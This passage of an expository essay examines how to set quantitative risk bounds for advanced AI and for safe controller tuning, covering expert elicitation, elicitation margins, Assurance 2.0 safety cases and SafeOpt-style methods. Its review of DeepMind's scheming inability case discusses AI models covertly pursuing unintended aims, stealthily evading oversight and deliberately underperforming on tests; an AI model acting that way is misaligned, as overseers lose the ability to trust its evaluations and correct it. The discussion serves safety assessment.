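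To test this, the researchers compared the simulated experts with the nine human ones on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%. Their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the humans did, but this is little evidence of accuracy because one AI model played all five.

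In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of 2025 would reduce expected harm, partly because they thought clumsy AI tools would hinder the attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This cut off the long upper tail and lowered the average, so part of the apparent fall in risk came only from a different way of expressing uncertainty.

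In another check, SaferAI's researchers based the same estimate on two different benchmarks. The results differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points, which shows consistency but not accuracy. The simulated experts' estimates also followed the same trend as those of one of two groups of human experts. Only one check had known right answers. The AI model read descriptions of the Cybench puzzles and predicted how long the fastest human team had taken to solve each, and its predictions reflected how hard the puzzles were. This is evidence that it can judge how hard puzzles are, but nobody has shown that it can judge how much crime will follow when a model solves them. Murray and colleagues recommend using their figures to compare risks and set priorities, but advise against basing decisions on the exact values.

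### Common thresholds for AI companies

Regulators may not wait until someone has validated these methods. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act already calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report no consensus on what the state of the art is. Although several of them helped develop SaferAI's method, they also caution that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts. They want independent evaluators to check the models, and institutions to keep the models up to date.

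Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose using such models to set a common minimum standard, because companies' thresholds are hard to compare. In the policies they examined, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks referred to additional expected harm, OpenAI's referred to what a model can do, and Anthropic had none. Their common measure is expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI, and take the difference. They add up these differences and multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for a model the public can use over the internet, less for restricted access and possibly more for a model anyone can download.

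The limit on expected harm is a tolerance, but someone has to estimate everything else in the formula, and the result depends heavily on those estimates. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose a regulator allowed an AI model to add at most $1 billion a year. The model would reach this limit by increasing the damage by 0.2% if the baseline is $500 billion, but by 1% if it is $100 billion. If the regulator counted only the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, the permitted increase would be 6%, which is 30 times the increase permitted under the $500 billion estimate.

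The values in their cyber model are the researchers' illustrations, and they say a mature version would need expert estimates and audited measurements. They also warn that some parts of the model are not conservative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to set any numerical threshold, and used the model only to identify what is missing. For AI systems that automate AI research, they stopped using expected harm and based the threshold on whether AI progress speeds up. A shared formula is useful because it makes companies' claims comparable, but if all the companies use the same wrong baseline, all their claims will be wrong.

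### A central estimate or an upper limit

These methods produce a central estimate with an interval around it, but a guarantee needs an upper limit that the risk does not exceed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* illustrates what a risk model can deliver with the claim that, above a certain benchmark score, one can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. That would be a good reason to withhold a model, but releasing one safely requires a claim that the damage will stay below some amount.

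A cautious regulator could use the top of the interval as the limit. For the ransomware scenario with the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' answers give a most likely value of about $103 million a year and a 90% interval from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, so the limit would be $1.75 billion. That is an upper limit on what most of the simulated experts' answers imply, but it is a limit on the risk only if those answers are well calibrated, which nobody has been able to check.

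Pooling the experts' estimates can also set the upper limit too low. Suppose eight of nine experts expect little damage and the ninth expects far more, with no overlap between the ninth's range and the others'. The ninth expert then supplies the top 11% of the pooled distribution. The pooled 95th percentile cuts off the highest 5%, which is 45% of the ninth expert's own distribution. If that expert is right, the damage has a 45% chance of exceeding the supposed upper limit. The Bayesian safety filter avoids this problem by using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, but there is no comparable rule for deciding which pessimistic experts' estimates to keep.

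The interval also describes only uncertainty about the average, so it doesn't show how bad a single year could be. If an attack that costs $10 billion happens once a century, the expected damage is $100 million a year. Experts sure of both figures would give a very narrow interval around $100 million, even though the damage in the year of the attack would be $10 billion. Both SaferAI papers acknowledge that the method probably handles rare catastrophes badly, and recommend modelling them separately.

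Supporters of this approach still see a need for guarantees. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarine operations. They found that each combines probability estimates for most risks with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They want the same for AI, but today's models are too opaque for such guarantees, so they call for research into systems that engineers can prove are safe. Until such systems exist, experts' estimates can help a company decide which risk to reduce first, but they can't establish that the worst risk is below a limit.

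## Fifth view: examine the argument and its doubts

A prior, a calibrated threshold or an expert's estimate can support a claim of safety only as part of an argument, and that argument can be wrong even if every number in it is sound. Supporters of a fifth approach want developers to write out the whole argument as a safety case so that critics can look for flawed steps. Inability arguments are the simplest example, because they need little more than a test score and a few assumptions.

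### A test score and two margins

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of tasks that represent a dangerous skill, and the developer believes that a model able to solve 50% would be dangerous. Comparing 30 with 50 isn't enough. Other people may get more out of the model than the testers did, so the developer adds a margin for capability elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. The model or its near successors may also improve before the next round of tests, so a second margin covers growth. With margins of 10 and 5 points, the sum is

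30 + 10 + 5 = 45

which is below 50, and the developer concludes that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If the true elicitation gap is 21 points, the model can already solve 51% of the tasks, and the conclusion is false before any growth. If the model also grows by the full 5 points, the breaking value for the elicitation gap is only 15.

The 50% is mostly a supplied bound rather than a tolerance, because whether a model that solves half of these tasks would be dangerous is largely a question of fact. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, acknowledges that such thresholds can be abstract. Before anyone can test whether a model "meaningfully" helps an amateur do damage, someone has to say how much help is meaningful. According to the same paper, developers usually set the safety buffer in months or in "effective compute", a measure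 of the resources used in training. Converting months into points requires another estimate, of how fast models improve. If they gain two points a month, a 5-point margin lasts two and a half months.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds the growth margin into "alert thresholds", which should give warning that a model could reach a dangerous level before the company next assesses it. The company may test more often or move the thresholds if progress is too fast for the margin. It may also adjust a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level. This makes sense when the original threshold was too strict, but it also means that the company can decide how sensitive the warning should be after its own model has triggered it.

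Gemini 3 Pro, for example, met the alert threshold for cyberattacks after solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, but it completed none of a newer set of 13. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model had not reached the dangerous level itself, and says that this judgement allows a safety margin for the limits of the tests and of the company's understanding of the threats. To check that judgement, an outsider would need the margin in the same units as the scores.

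### How much better elicitation raises scores

In several recent measurements, a margin of 10 points would have been too small. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gave six models much larger token budgets and let them submit answers repeatedly. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) varied the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Starace also cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues that compared weak and strong elicitation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

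| What the testers changed | Benchmark | Rise in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Budget raised from 64,000 to 5 million tokens | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 on average |
| Budget raised from 1 million to 10 million tokens | FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 on average |
| Budget raised from 16 million to 30 million tokens | SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.3 on average |
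| Repeated submissions allowed | Five benchmarks | 6.4 to 17.3 on average |
| Best scaffold instead of worst | GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | up to 28 |
| Strong elicitation instead of weak | SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 29 |

The gains from bigger budgets and repeated submissions overlap, so adding them would count some of the improvement twice. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. Whether this exaggerates a model's ability depends on whether the user can tell which answer is right. A patient given a dozen diagnoses can't, but a programmer can run code to see whether it works. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points when the models got no feedback and 25.2 when they were told whether each answer was correct.

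The 28-point gap on GAIA is for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, and it excludes runs that a software fault interrupted. Counting those runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. The worst scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the gap. For GPT-5.5, the gap on the same tasks was about 6 points.

On the harder tasks in Starace's experiment, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold, although Starace had predicted that better models would need less help. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' lead over older ones usually grows with larger budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate each generation's abilities by more than the last. In a set of cybersecurity challenges, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. A margin based on last year's models could therefore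 be too small for this year's.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about capability that leaves out how the testers elicited it is really a claim about a testing configuration. A developer who reports the full configuration still has to choose a margin, and these measurements give little help. They range from almost nothing to 29 points, and each compares methods that testers already know. The margin has to cover the gap between the developer's test and the best method anyone finds while the model is in use, and that gap could be larger than any of those measured. If the developer in the opening example adopted a margin of 28 points, only models that scored below 17% could pass.

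### Claims, evidence and defeaters

No margin covers the possibility that the tasks measure the wrong skill. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases, to bring out doubts of this kind. They think confidence should come from finding and answering every credible doubt, until none remains that could change the decision. They would assign probabilities only to arguments that have survived this scrutiny.

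Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply the method to a hypothetical argument that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They developed the argument from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack nobody has thought of, so part of the argument relies on noticing a new kind of attack and taking the model offline within seven days.

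"Within seven days" is a claim, a statement that can be true or false. It depends on three smaller claims: that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that the developer revises the safety case within the next five, and that the developer takes the model offline within one more. These add up to seven days only if each step begins as soon as the previous one ends, so the argument must also state this condition, which the method calls a side-claim. Evidence is data that support a claim, such as a successful shutdown drill. A drill supports the claim about shutdown only if it resembles a real emergency, which is another side-claim.

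A defeater can challenge any of these parts. If earlier attacks went unnoticed for weeks, that would rebut the claim about detection. If the testers timed the drill badly, that would undermine the evidence. If managers tend to ignore the procedure when under pressure to keep the model running, that would undercut the inference from a successful drill to a successful shutdown.

Under Assurance 2.0, one unanswered doubt, called a defeater, leaves unsupported the claim it challenges and every claim that depends on it, however strong the other evidence is. The developer has to refute the doubt, change the system or the argument, or assess the remaining risk and explicitly accept it. This is much stricter than pooling experts' estimates, where eight confident answers can outweigh a ninth expert's sound objection.

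### Why the probabilities came out near zero

Decision-makers would still like to know how confident they should be. Barrett and colleagues therefore gave a probability to each of the seven parts of the seven-day argument, which are the evidence for the three smaller claims, a side-claim for each piece of evidence, and the side-claim about delays. The values were hypothetical and lay between 60% and 90%. If the parts are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

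0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

Another method adds up the doubts. The chance that at least one part is false can't be more than the sum of the chances that each is false, whether or not the parts are independent. Here the sum is 150%, so the method can't guarantee any confidence above zero.

By either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part to be 95% confident in the whole argument. This argument is only a fragment of a full safety case. By the same arithmetic, a case with 70 parts would require 99.93% confidence in each.

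Barrett and colleagues expect that even 99.3% would be extremely hard to reach for claims about how people and organisations will behave. They tried using a panel of AI models to produce the probabilities, which makes the process easier to repeat but doesn't ensure that the numbers are right. Under the formulas, every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, so a careful argument can score worse than a vague one. The parts are also unlikely to be independent, since the same team and budget may support both detection and shutdown. Bloomfield and Rushby let analysts correct the results by hand for some of these effects, but the corrections are themselves subjective.

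A more basic obstacle is that the argument is circular. The developer monitors for new kinds of attack because nobody can foresee them. If the monitoring might miss some, Assurance 2.0 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk. That assessment requires an estimate of how likely and how harmful the unforeseen attacks are, but the developer turned to monitoring because nobody could make that estimate.

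Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the absolute values mean little and recommend them only for comparisons. If refuting the doubt about detection raised confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, and refuting the doubt about shutdown raised it only to 0.20, the developer would have a reason to investigate detection first. Practitioners are mostly sceptical of numerical methods for judging safety cases. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative opinion of them and only one had a positive opinion. Barrett and colleagues still found it worthwhile to look for the numbers, because doing so exposed weak points in the argument.

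### Six reviewers and one safety case

An outside team has since applied Assurance 2.0 to a developer's own argument. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end. Bloomfield co-authored the review, so supporters of the method were testing it.

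DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both. If both abilities are necessary, showing that one is missing is enough, so this argument should be stronger than one in which every step must hold. With 80% confidence that each ability is missing and independent errors, the chance of being wrong about both is only 4%. But the errors may well not be independent. Poor elicitation would distort both sets of tests. So would deliberate underperformance by the model, and the reviewers found no argument that ruled this out.

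The reviewers also could not tell exactly what the case was supposed to rule out, because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". Elsewhere the company had described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to adopt their own definition, which was losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind is right to let society decide how much harm to tolerate, but a developer who claims that a model cannot cause severe harm has to say what would count as severe, because otherwise no evidence could prove the claim wrong.

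DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. This is a growth margin expressed in time, and the reviewers found no measurable justification for it. They wanted the case to name the events that would end its validity early, such as a jump in test scores. They were concerned that developers are actively improving some of the abilities the case says are missing, since planning and awareness of context make a product more useful. DeepMind published the case in May 2025, so the four months had run out long before the review appeared in April 2026.

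The high bar for stealth came from a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. A diagram in the case cited "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that contained neither. They called the argument an intuitive analogy. It holds only if oversight of employees really has been sufficient, if companies supervise AI at least as closely, and if AI resembles people in the ways that matter for supervision. DeepMind had listed reasons to doubt the last two conditions, for instance that AI works much faster, but had not answered them. If the analogy fails, the bar should be lower, because a model less stealthy than the best humans could still evade oversight.

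The reviewers offer two counterexamples, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012. In both, a faulty software change got past ordinary controls. The CrowdStrike outage contradicts DeepMind's literal claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. But nobody in either case was trying to evade oversight, so these cases are weak evidence of how much stealth a saboteur would need. Knight Capital's loss of about $460 million is also below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

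The reviewers judged the test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use. One reason was that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness followed the same pattern, so the reviewers counted the 11 as roughly three distinct tests. If earlier failures already make the next one 95% likely, seeing it can raise confidence in the claim by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The reviewers did not put numbers on the strength of the evidence in their main findings because they considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective.

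How serious these gaps are depends on what the case was for. The reviewers applied the standard appropriate to a release decision but could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had meant it as research. Google DeepMind had reused the same tests for Gemini 3 Pro, and it explained there that it did not yet link them to explicit criteria for accepting risk because research in this area was at an early stage. That supports the view that the case was meant as research. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument at all and regarded the gaps as typical of the field. Vague terms are a problem either way. The framework that DeepMind published six days before the date of the review distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, objects that it does not explain how the two differ in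 practice.

Feakins and colleagues have a broader complaint about safety cases for AI, which is that developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. Outside critics who try to show that the system is unsafe, as the six reviewers did, are a good defence against this. But the reviewers' four person-months covered only one round of criticism, and a company in a hurry to release a model may not wait for several.

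### Comparing an argument with a tolerance

Suppose a regulator accepts at most a one in 10,000 chance of severe harm per year. A developer who reports that no credible doubt remains has not shown that the risk is below this limit, because the report gives no probability to compare with it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that a traditional safety case, by contrast, substantiates a defined claim, which engineers typically derive from a risk threshold.

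Bloomfield and Rushby answer by putting the number inside the claim. The developer claims that the chance of severe harm is at most one in 10,000 a year and argues for that figure, and critics attack the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare the two levels to a weather forecast. "It will be sunny" is the claim, and the forecaster's record of being right 19 times out of 20 is a reason to believe it. For a system that fails often enough to measure, or one that can pass many realistic tests, the argument could use the rule of three or conservative Bayesian inference. Its defeaters would include correlated tests and graders that miss failures. The regulator can then compare the claimed figure with the tolerance and use the unanswered doubts to decide whether to believe the figure. Supporters can fairly add that a poorly founded probability is no easier to compare. For example, the seven-day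 argument scored 0% or 17% from the same inputs, depending on the formula.

This works much less well for an inability argument, whose evidence is a test score and two margins, none of which is a probability of harm. Someone also has to decide which doubts are credible enough to need an answer, and that decision sets a kind of tolerance without giving it a number. In aviation and car manufacturing, standards specify how much assurance work is required for a given level of risk. Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that no such standard exists for the most advanced AI, so developers have to decide for themselves when they have answered enough doubts. In the opening example, even a developer who had answered every objection would need to estimate the probability that the elicitation gap is below 15 points.

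## Can the bound be learned from data?

The most direct tests of learning a bound from data come from safe Bayesian optimization, the family of tuning methods that includes SafeOpt. These methods need a limit on how rough an unknown function can be. Some researchers have replaced that limit with one that engineers understand better, and others estimate it from the machine's own measurements. Both approaches improve on a guess but still depend on an assumption about settings nobody has tried.

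### How SafeOpt chooses its next trial

Suppose an engineer is tuning the controller of a robot arm. Each setting x has a true performance f(x), and the arm may crash if f(x) is below a threshold h. The engineer knows one safe setting, can measure performance only with noise, and wants to find the best setting without trying an unsafe one.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, predicts the performance of untried settings from the measurements so far. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is small near settings already tried and grows further away. These define a confidence band:

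μ(x) − β × σ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ μ(x) + β × σ(x)

In a popular version, the algorithm tries a setting only if the bottom of the band is at or above h. The original version also uses a limit on how steeply performance can change. Safety depends on β, which sets the width of the band. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, by Christian Fiedler and colleagues, recommends

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(D/δ))

Here δ is the accepted probability that f leaves the band anywhere at any time. R limits the noise, and λ is the model's assumed noise variance. Software computes D from the settings tried so far. B is the supplied upper bound on the RKHS norm of f.

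A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is roughly the set of functions one can build by adding up bumps of a chosen shape, called the kernel. The kernel also determines the model's assumed similarity between two settings, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The norm measures a function's roughness. Suppose performance is +1 at one setting and −1 at another. If the settings have a similarity of 0, the smoothest function through both points has a norm of 1.4. If their similarity is 0.9, the function has to drop more abruptly, and its norm is at least 4.5. At 0.99, it is at least 14.

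### What a wrong norm does

Engineers who use SafeOpt have generally not calculated β. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) reports that, as far as its authors know, every application used a rule of thumb instead of the norm, and β is often 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues tested this practice on artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10, for which the formula gives a β above 10. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, with new noise each time. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs when β was fixed at 2, and in none when β was calculated from the true norm. When β was calculated from a norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although δ was 1%, which allows about 100.

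They repeated the experiment on 100 functions. The last row of the table is for LoSBO, their own alternative.

| What the researchers supplied | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 89% |
| Norm of 2.5 | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 89% |
| Norm of 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30% | 82% |
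| Norm of 20 | 0% | 0% | 68% | 77% |
| Slope limit (LoSBO) | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 91% |

The 2,862 and 1,338 unsafe runs come from the worst of the 100 functions. On average, a norm of 2.5 seems to meet the 1% guarantee. But that guarantee is supposed to hold for every function within the norm limit, and an engineer has only one machine, which could be the worst case.

Supplying twice the correct norm prevented most runs from starting. For example, suppose the model predicts that a new setting will perform 1 point above the threshold, with an uncertainty of 0.08, and that the noise term in β is 1. With B = 10, β is 11 and the bottom of the band is 0.12 points above the threshold, so SafeOpt can try the setting. With B = 20, the bottom is 0.68 points below the threshold, so SafeOpt rejects a setting that may be safe. If it rejects every new setting, it never gets the data that would narrow the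 band. A Bayesian safety filter that gives weight to too many pessimistic theories gets stuck in much the same way.

An engineer can't solve this by choosing a moderately large B, because nobody can say what "moderately large" means. Mathematicians have many formulas for the norm, for instance as a weighted sum over a function's frequencies, but engineers don't seem to be able to use any of them to turn what they know into a number. The norm also depends on the kernel, so a bound of 10 may be generous with one kernel and too low with another. When the researchers gave SafeOpt a kernel four times too wide, 943 of 10,000 runs on one function were unsafe. Some theoretical work still assumes the number is given, including *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025).

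### Limiting the slope instead

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, replaces the norm with two limits that engineers can interpret. L is the most that performance can change per unit of change in the setting, and E is the largest possible measurement error. After measuring y at one setting, LoSBO considers another setting at distance d safe if

y − E − L × d ≥ h

The guarantee holds because true performance at the measured setting is at least y − E and can fall by at most L × d over a distance d. For example, if the reading is 5, the largest error is 0.5, the threshold is 1, and performance is assumed to change by at most 2 per turn of a dial, LoSBO may move the dial by up to 1.75 turns. If performance can actually change by 4 per turn, it could be as low as −2.5 after that move, far below the threshold.

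If L and E are correct, every trial is certain to be safe. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose among the safe settings, but a bad model can only waste trials, not make them unsafe. The original SafeOpt needed both L and a bound on the norm. LoSBO doesn't need the bound on the norm, but it does need a strict limit on the noise, whereas SafeOpt tolerates rare large errors.

LoSBO did best in the experiments, but the researchers had calculated its slope limit, L, from the test functions by taking the steepest slope and adding 10%. Nobody can do this for an unknown function, so the experiments show how useful a correct limit is, but not how often engineers would choose one correctly. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving the limit from physics or detailed simulations, and leaves practitioners to judge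 each case. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also suggests a sensitivity analysis but warns that finding the limit "is not trivial". The automotive study shows that the approach is practical enough to tune the steering of a real test vehicle along a planned path.

### Estimating the norm while the machine runs

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but estimates it from data. It generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, averages their norms and adds a margin because the number of functions is finite. With few measurements, the random functions can vary wildly, so the estimate is high. In an example with a true norm of 1, the estimate was 5.7 after five measurements, 3.0 after 20 and 1.7 after 50.

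Their proof assumes that the random functions are, on average, at least as rough as the true one. They acknowledge that this can fail, especially if the true function is very rough, there are few measurements, and the random functions are too smooth. They did not prove that the whole algorithm is safe, and left that for later work.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, supplied that proof. They generate 1,000 random functions, sort them by norm and take a value near the top as B. They assume that the true function's norm is one more draw from the same distribution, in which case it is probably lower than B. With the settings in their experiments, the algorithm can ignore the largest norms, almost 80 of them, as outliers. The theorem then gives 99% confidence that the algorithm will stay safe throughout with at least 89% probability.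 Ignoring only the single largest norm would cut the permitted risk from 11% to under 2%, but would raise B and make the algorithm more cautious.

In a test, the estimate was too low for two of 200 artificial functions, well within the 10% that the theorem allows. On six simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, the method improved performance without a violation. SafeOpt often crashed with a low guess for the norm, and with a high guess it mostly explored little or stopped early. The method also tuned a real pendulum in 30 trials without a failure. These results make a good case for estimating the norm instead of guessing it. But the researchers built the 200 functions much as the algorithm builds its random ones, so the test was a weak check of the assumption that the two kinds of function are alike.

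### What each side says about the other

Tokmak and colleagues object that engineers usually don't know the slope or noise limits either, and that estimating a slope is about as hard as estimating a norm. Fiedler and colleagues object to estimating the slope from data when no failure is acceptable, because the trials needed for the estimate must already be safe. The same objection applies to the norm. Starting with a high estimate and lowering it as data accumulate, as in the *PACSBO* example, partly addresses this objection.

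A harder problem is that all the data come from settings the algorithm classifies as safe, while the function may be roughest elsewhere. Tokmak and colleagues expect this, and describe a system whose distance from balance is multiplied by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999, less than 0.005% of the original distance remains after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, the distance has grown about 22,000-fold. Trials with a well below 1 would give little warning of this growth. The researchers respond by estimating the norm separately in small regions around past trials, so that rough behaviour far away does not make the algorithm needlessly cautious. This is reasonable as long as the regions contain only smooth behaviour, but the algorithm explores by moving outwards, and the function may change sharply in the next region.

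They also concede that their assumption amounts to a prior. The machine is one fixed object, and nobody can draw samples from the process that produced it, so they "essentially are in the Bayesian setting". Fiedler's side wants a guarantee that holds for every function within the stated limits. A guarantee based on the estimated norm holds with some probability over a population of functions that someone has to choose.

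Neither assumption implies the other. A function whose norm is below a fixed limit of 10 could still be so unlike the random functions that the estimate is too low. The estimate might also be high enough for a function with a norm of 50, which exceeds that limit.

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) no longer use the norm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*. They generate random functions that fit the data and draw the band around all of them. The method can even handle sudden jumps, but it requires the whole true function, not only its norm, to be one more draw from the generator.

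### A width that nobody can compute

Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty with a different task. In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, they want to find all the states from which a machine can stay out of danger, using recordings of its motion rather than equations. An earlier method needed a limit on the slope of the machine's dynamics. They say this limit is hard to certify from finite data, so they use a confidence band instead.

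The smallest β for which their proof guarantees safety is the largest ratio, at any point, of the model's error in predicting the dynamics to its uncertainty. Calculating it would require knowing the true dynamics, so they can only bound it with a chosen probability, assuming the dynamics are a random draw from a particular Gaussian process.

In one test, they made this assumption true by drawing the dynamics from that process. The largest gap was 4.41, and the method's β for 90% confidence was 4.73. The safe region it found covered 75% of the true one. The slope-based method covered only 51%, even with a slope limit calculated from the true dynamics.

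In a second test, the dynamics were random polynomials, so the prior was wrong. The band still held at the points the researchers checked, and with the best kernel it recovered 92% of the safe region, compared with 11% for the slope-based method. But with another kernel, the largest gap was 4.30 and β was 4.44, a margin of only 3%. The researchers could measure this margin because they had written the dynamics themselves, but an engineer with an unknown machine could not.

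### Why an assumption always remains

Two functions can agree at every setting tested even if one of them has a deep, narrow dip between two of those settings. The data can't show which function is the true one. Measurements can therefore prove a lower bound on a function's roughness, but not an upper bound. In the earlier example, exact readings of +1 and −1 at settings with a similarity of 0.9 prove that the norm is at least about 4.5. One more reading between them could raise that minimum by any amount. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) acknowledge in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that finite data can in general give only an underestimate.

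Statisticians, who have studied this problem for longer, would like confidence bands that are reliable for every function and narrower when the function is smooth. Patschkowski and Rohde (2016), in *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands*, note that such bands "provably do not exist" without an extra condition. The usual condition is self-similarity, which loosely means that a function is about as rough at fine scales as at coarse ones, so the roughness visible in the data indicates how rough the function is at scales too fine to observe.

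*Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) shows that if the function is self-similar, no one has to supply a bound on its size in advance. But the method has its own parameters, which determine which functions it excludes. *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity* (2018) proves that the constant defining self-similarity continues to have an influence, however much data is collected.

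To learn a bound from data, a developer has to assume something about what nobody has observed, and checking that assumption requires another one. Developers who estimate likelihood ratios to correct for changed conditions face the same problem, because they need a bound on the error of their estimates. More data can make the remaining assumption less demanding, but someone still has to decide which assumption to accept without checking it further.

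### Where it makes sense to stop

A slope limit is a good assumption to rely on if physics restricts how strongly a machine can react to a change in its settings. The limit then applies to untried settings for a reason that doesn't depend on the data. Measurements can also prove it wrong. Suppose two settings 0.1 units apart give readings of 5 and 3.5, and no reading can be off by more than 0.5. The slope must be at least 5 somewhere between them, so an engineer who supplied a limit of 2 knows to stop the trials. Data can similarly refute a norm limit, but engineers have no comparable way to judge beforehand whether the number is plausible.

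Estimating the norm is most convincing when the data are exact and trials are harmless, as when engineers want a fast approximation to a slow control program that they can run on a computer for any situation. Wenzel and colleagues developed their estimator for such cases. They evaluate the function on finer and finer grids, calculate the norm of the smoothest function through the points each time, and extrapolate. If the squared norm rises from 16 to 20 to 22 as the spacing halves, it appears to be approaching 24, which gives a norm of about 4.9.

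The theory requires the function to be somewhat smoother than the kernel alone implies, but nobody has to know by how much. If the function is too rough to have a finite norm, the calculated norms keep growing, which is easy to detect, according to the paper. A finite grid could still miss a narrow spike, but engineers can safely look for one by running more computations. The smoothness assumption is much easier to check than a guess at B. The method doesn't carry over directly to physical machines with noisy sensors, where some settings might destroy the machine.

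For a physical machine, the best evidence would come from many others of the same kind. Engineers could measure the performance of expendable prototypes at every setting, including the unsafe ones, then run the algorithm on each set of measurements and count how often it would have tried an unsafe setting. If it never did so on 300 prototypes, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1% for further machines from the same production line. By a similar calculation, two underestimates in 200 artificial functions put the rate of underestimates below about 3%, but only for functions generated by the researchers' method. The first machine of a new kind has no prototypes to test, so the estimate depends on whether the designer chose random functions that resemble the machine's performance.

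## Who can supply a credible bound?

A company that estimates how dangerous its own AI model could be usually knows more about the model than anyone else, but it also wants the model approved. Outside evaluators, experts on the harm in question, forecasters, insurers or regulators could supply the estimate instead. An estimate is more credible if the people who make it have access to the facts, a record of accuracy, little to gain from a particular answer, and something to lose if they are wrong. None of these candidates does well on all four criteria.

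### A survey of 16 employees

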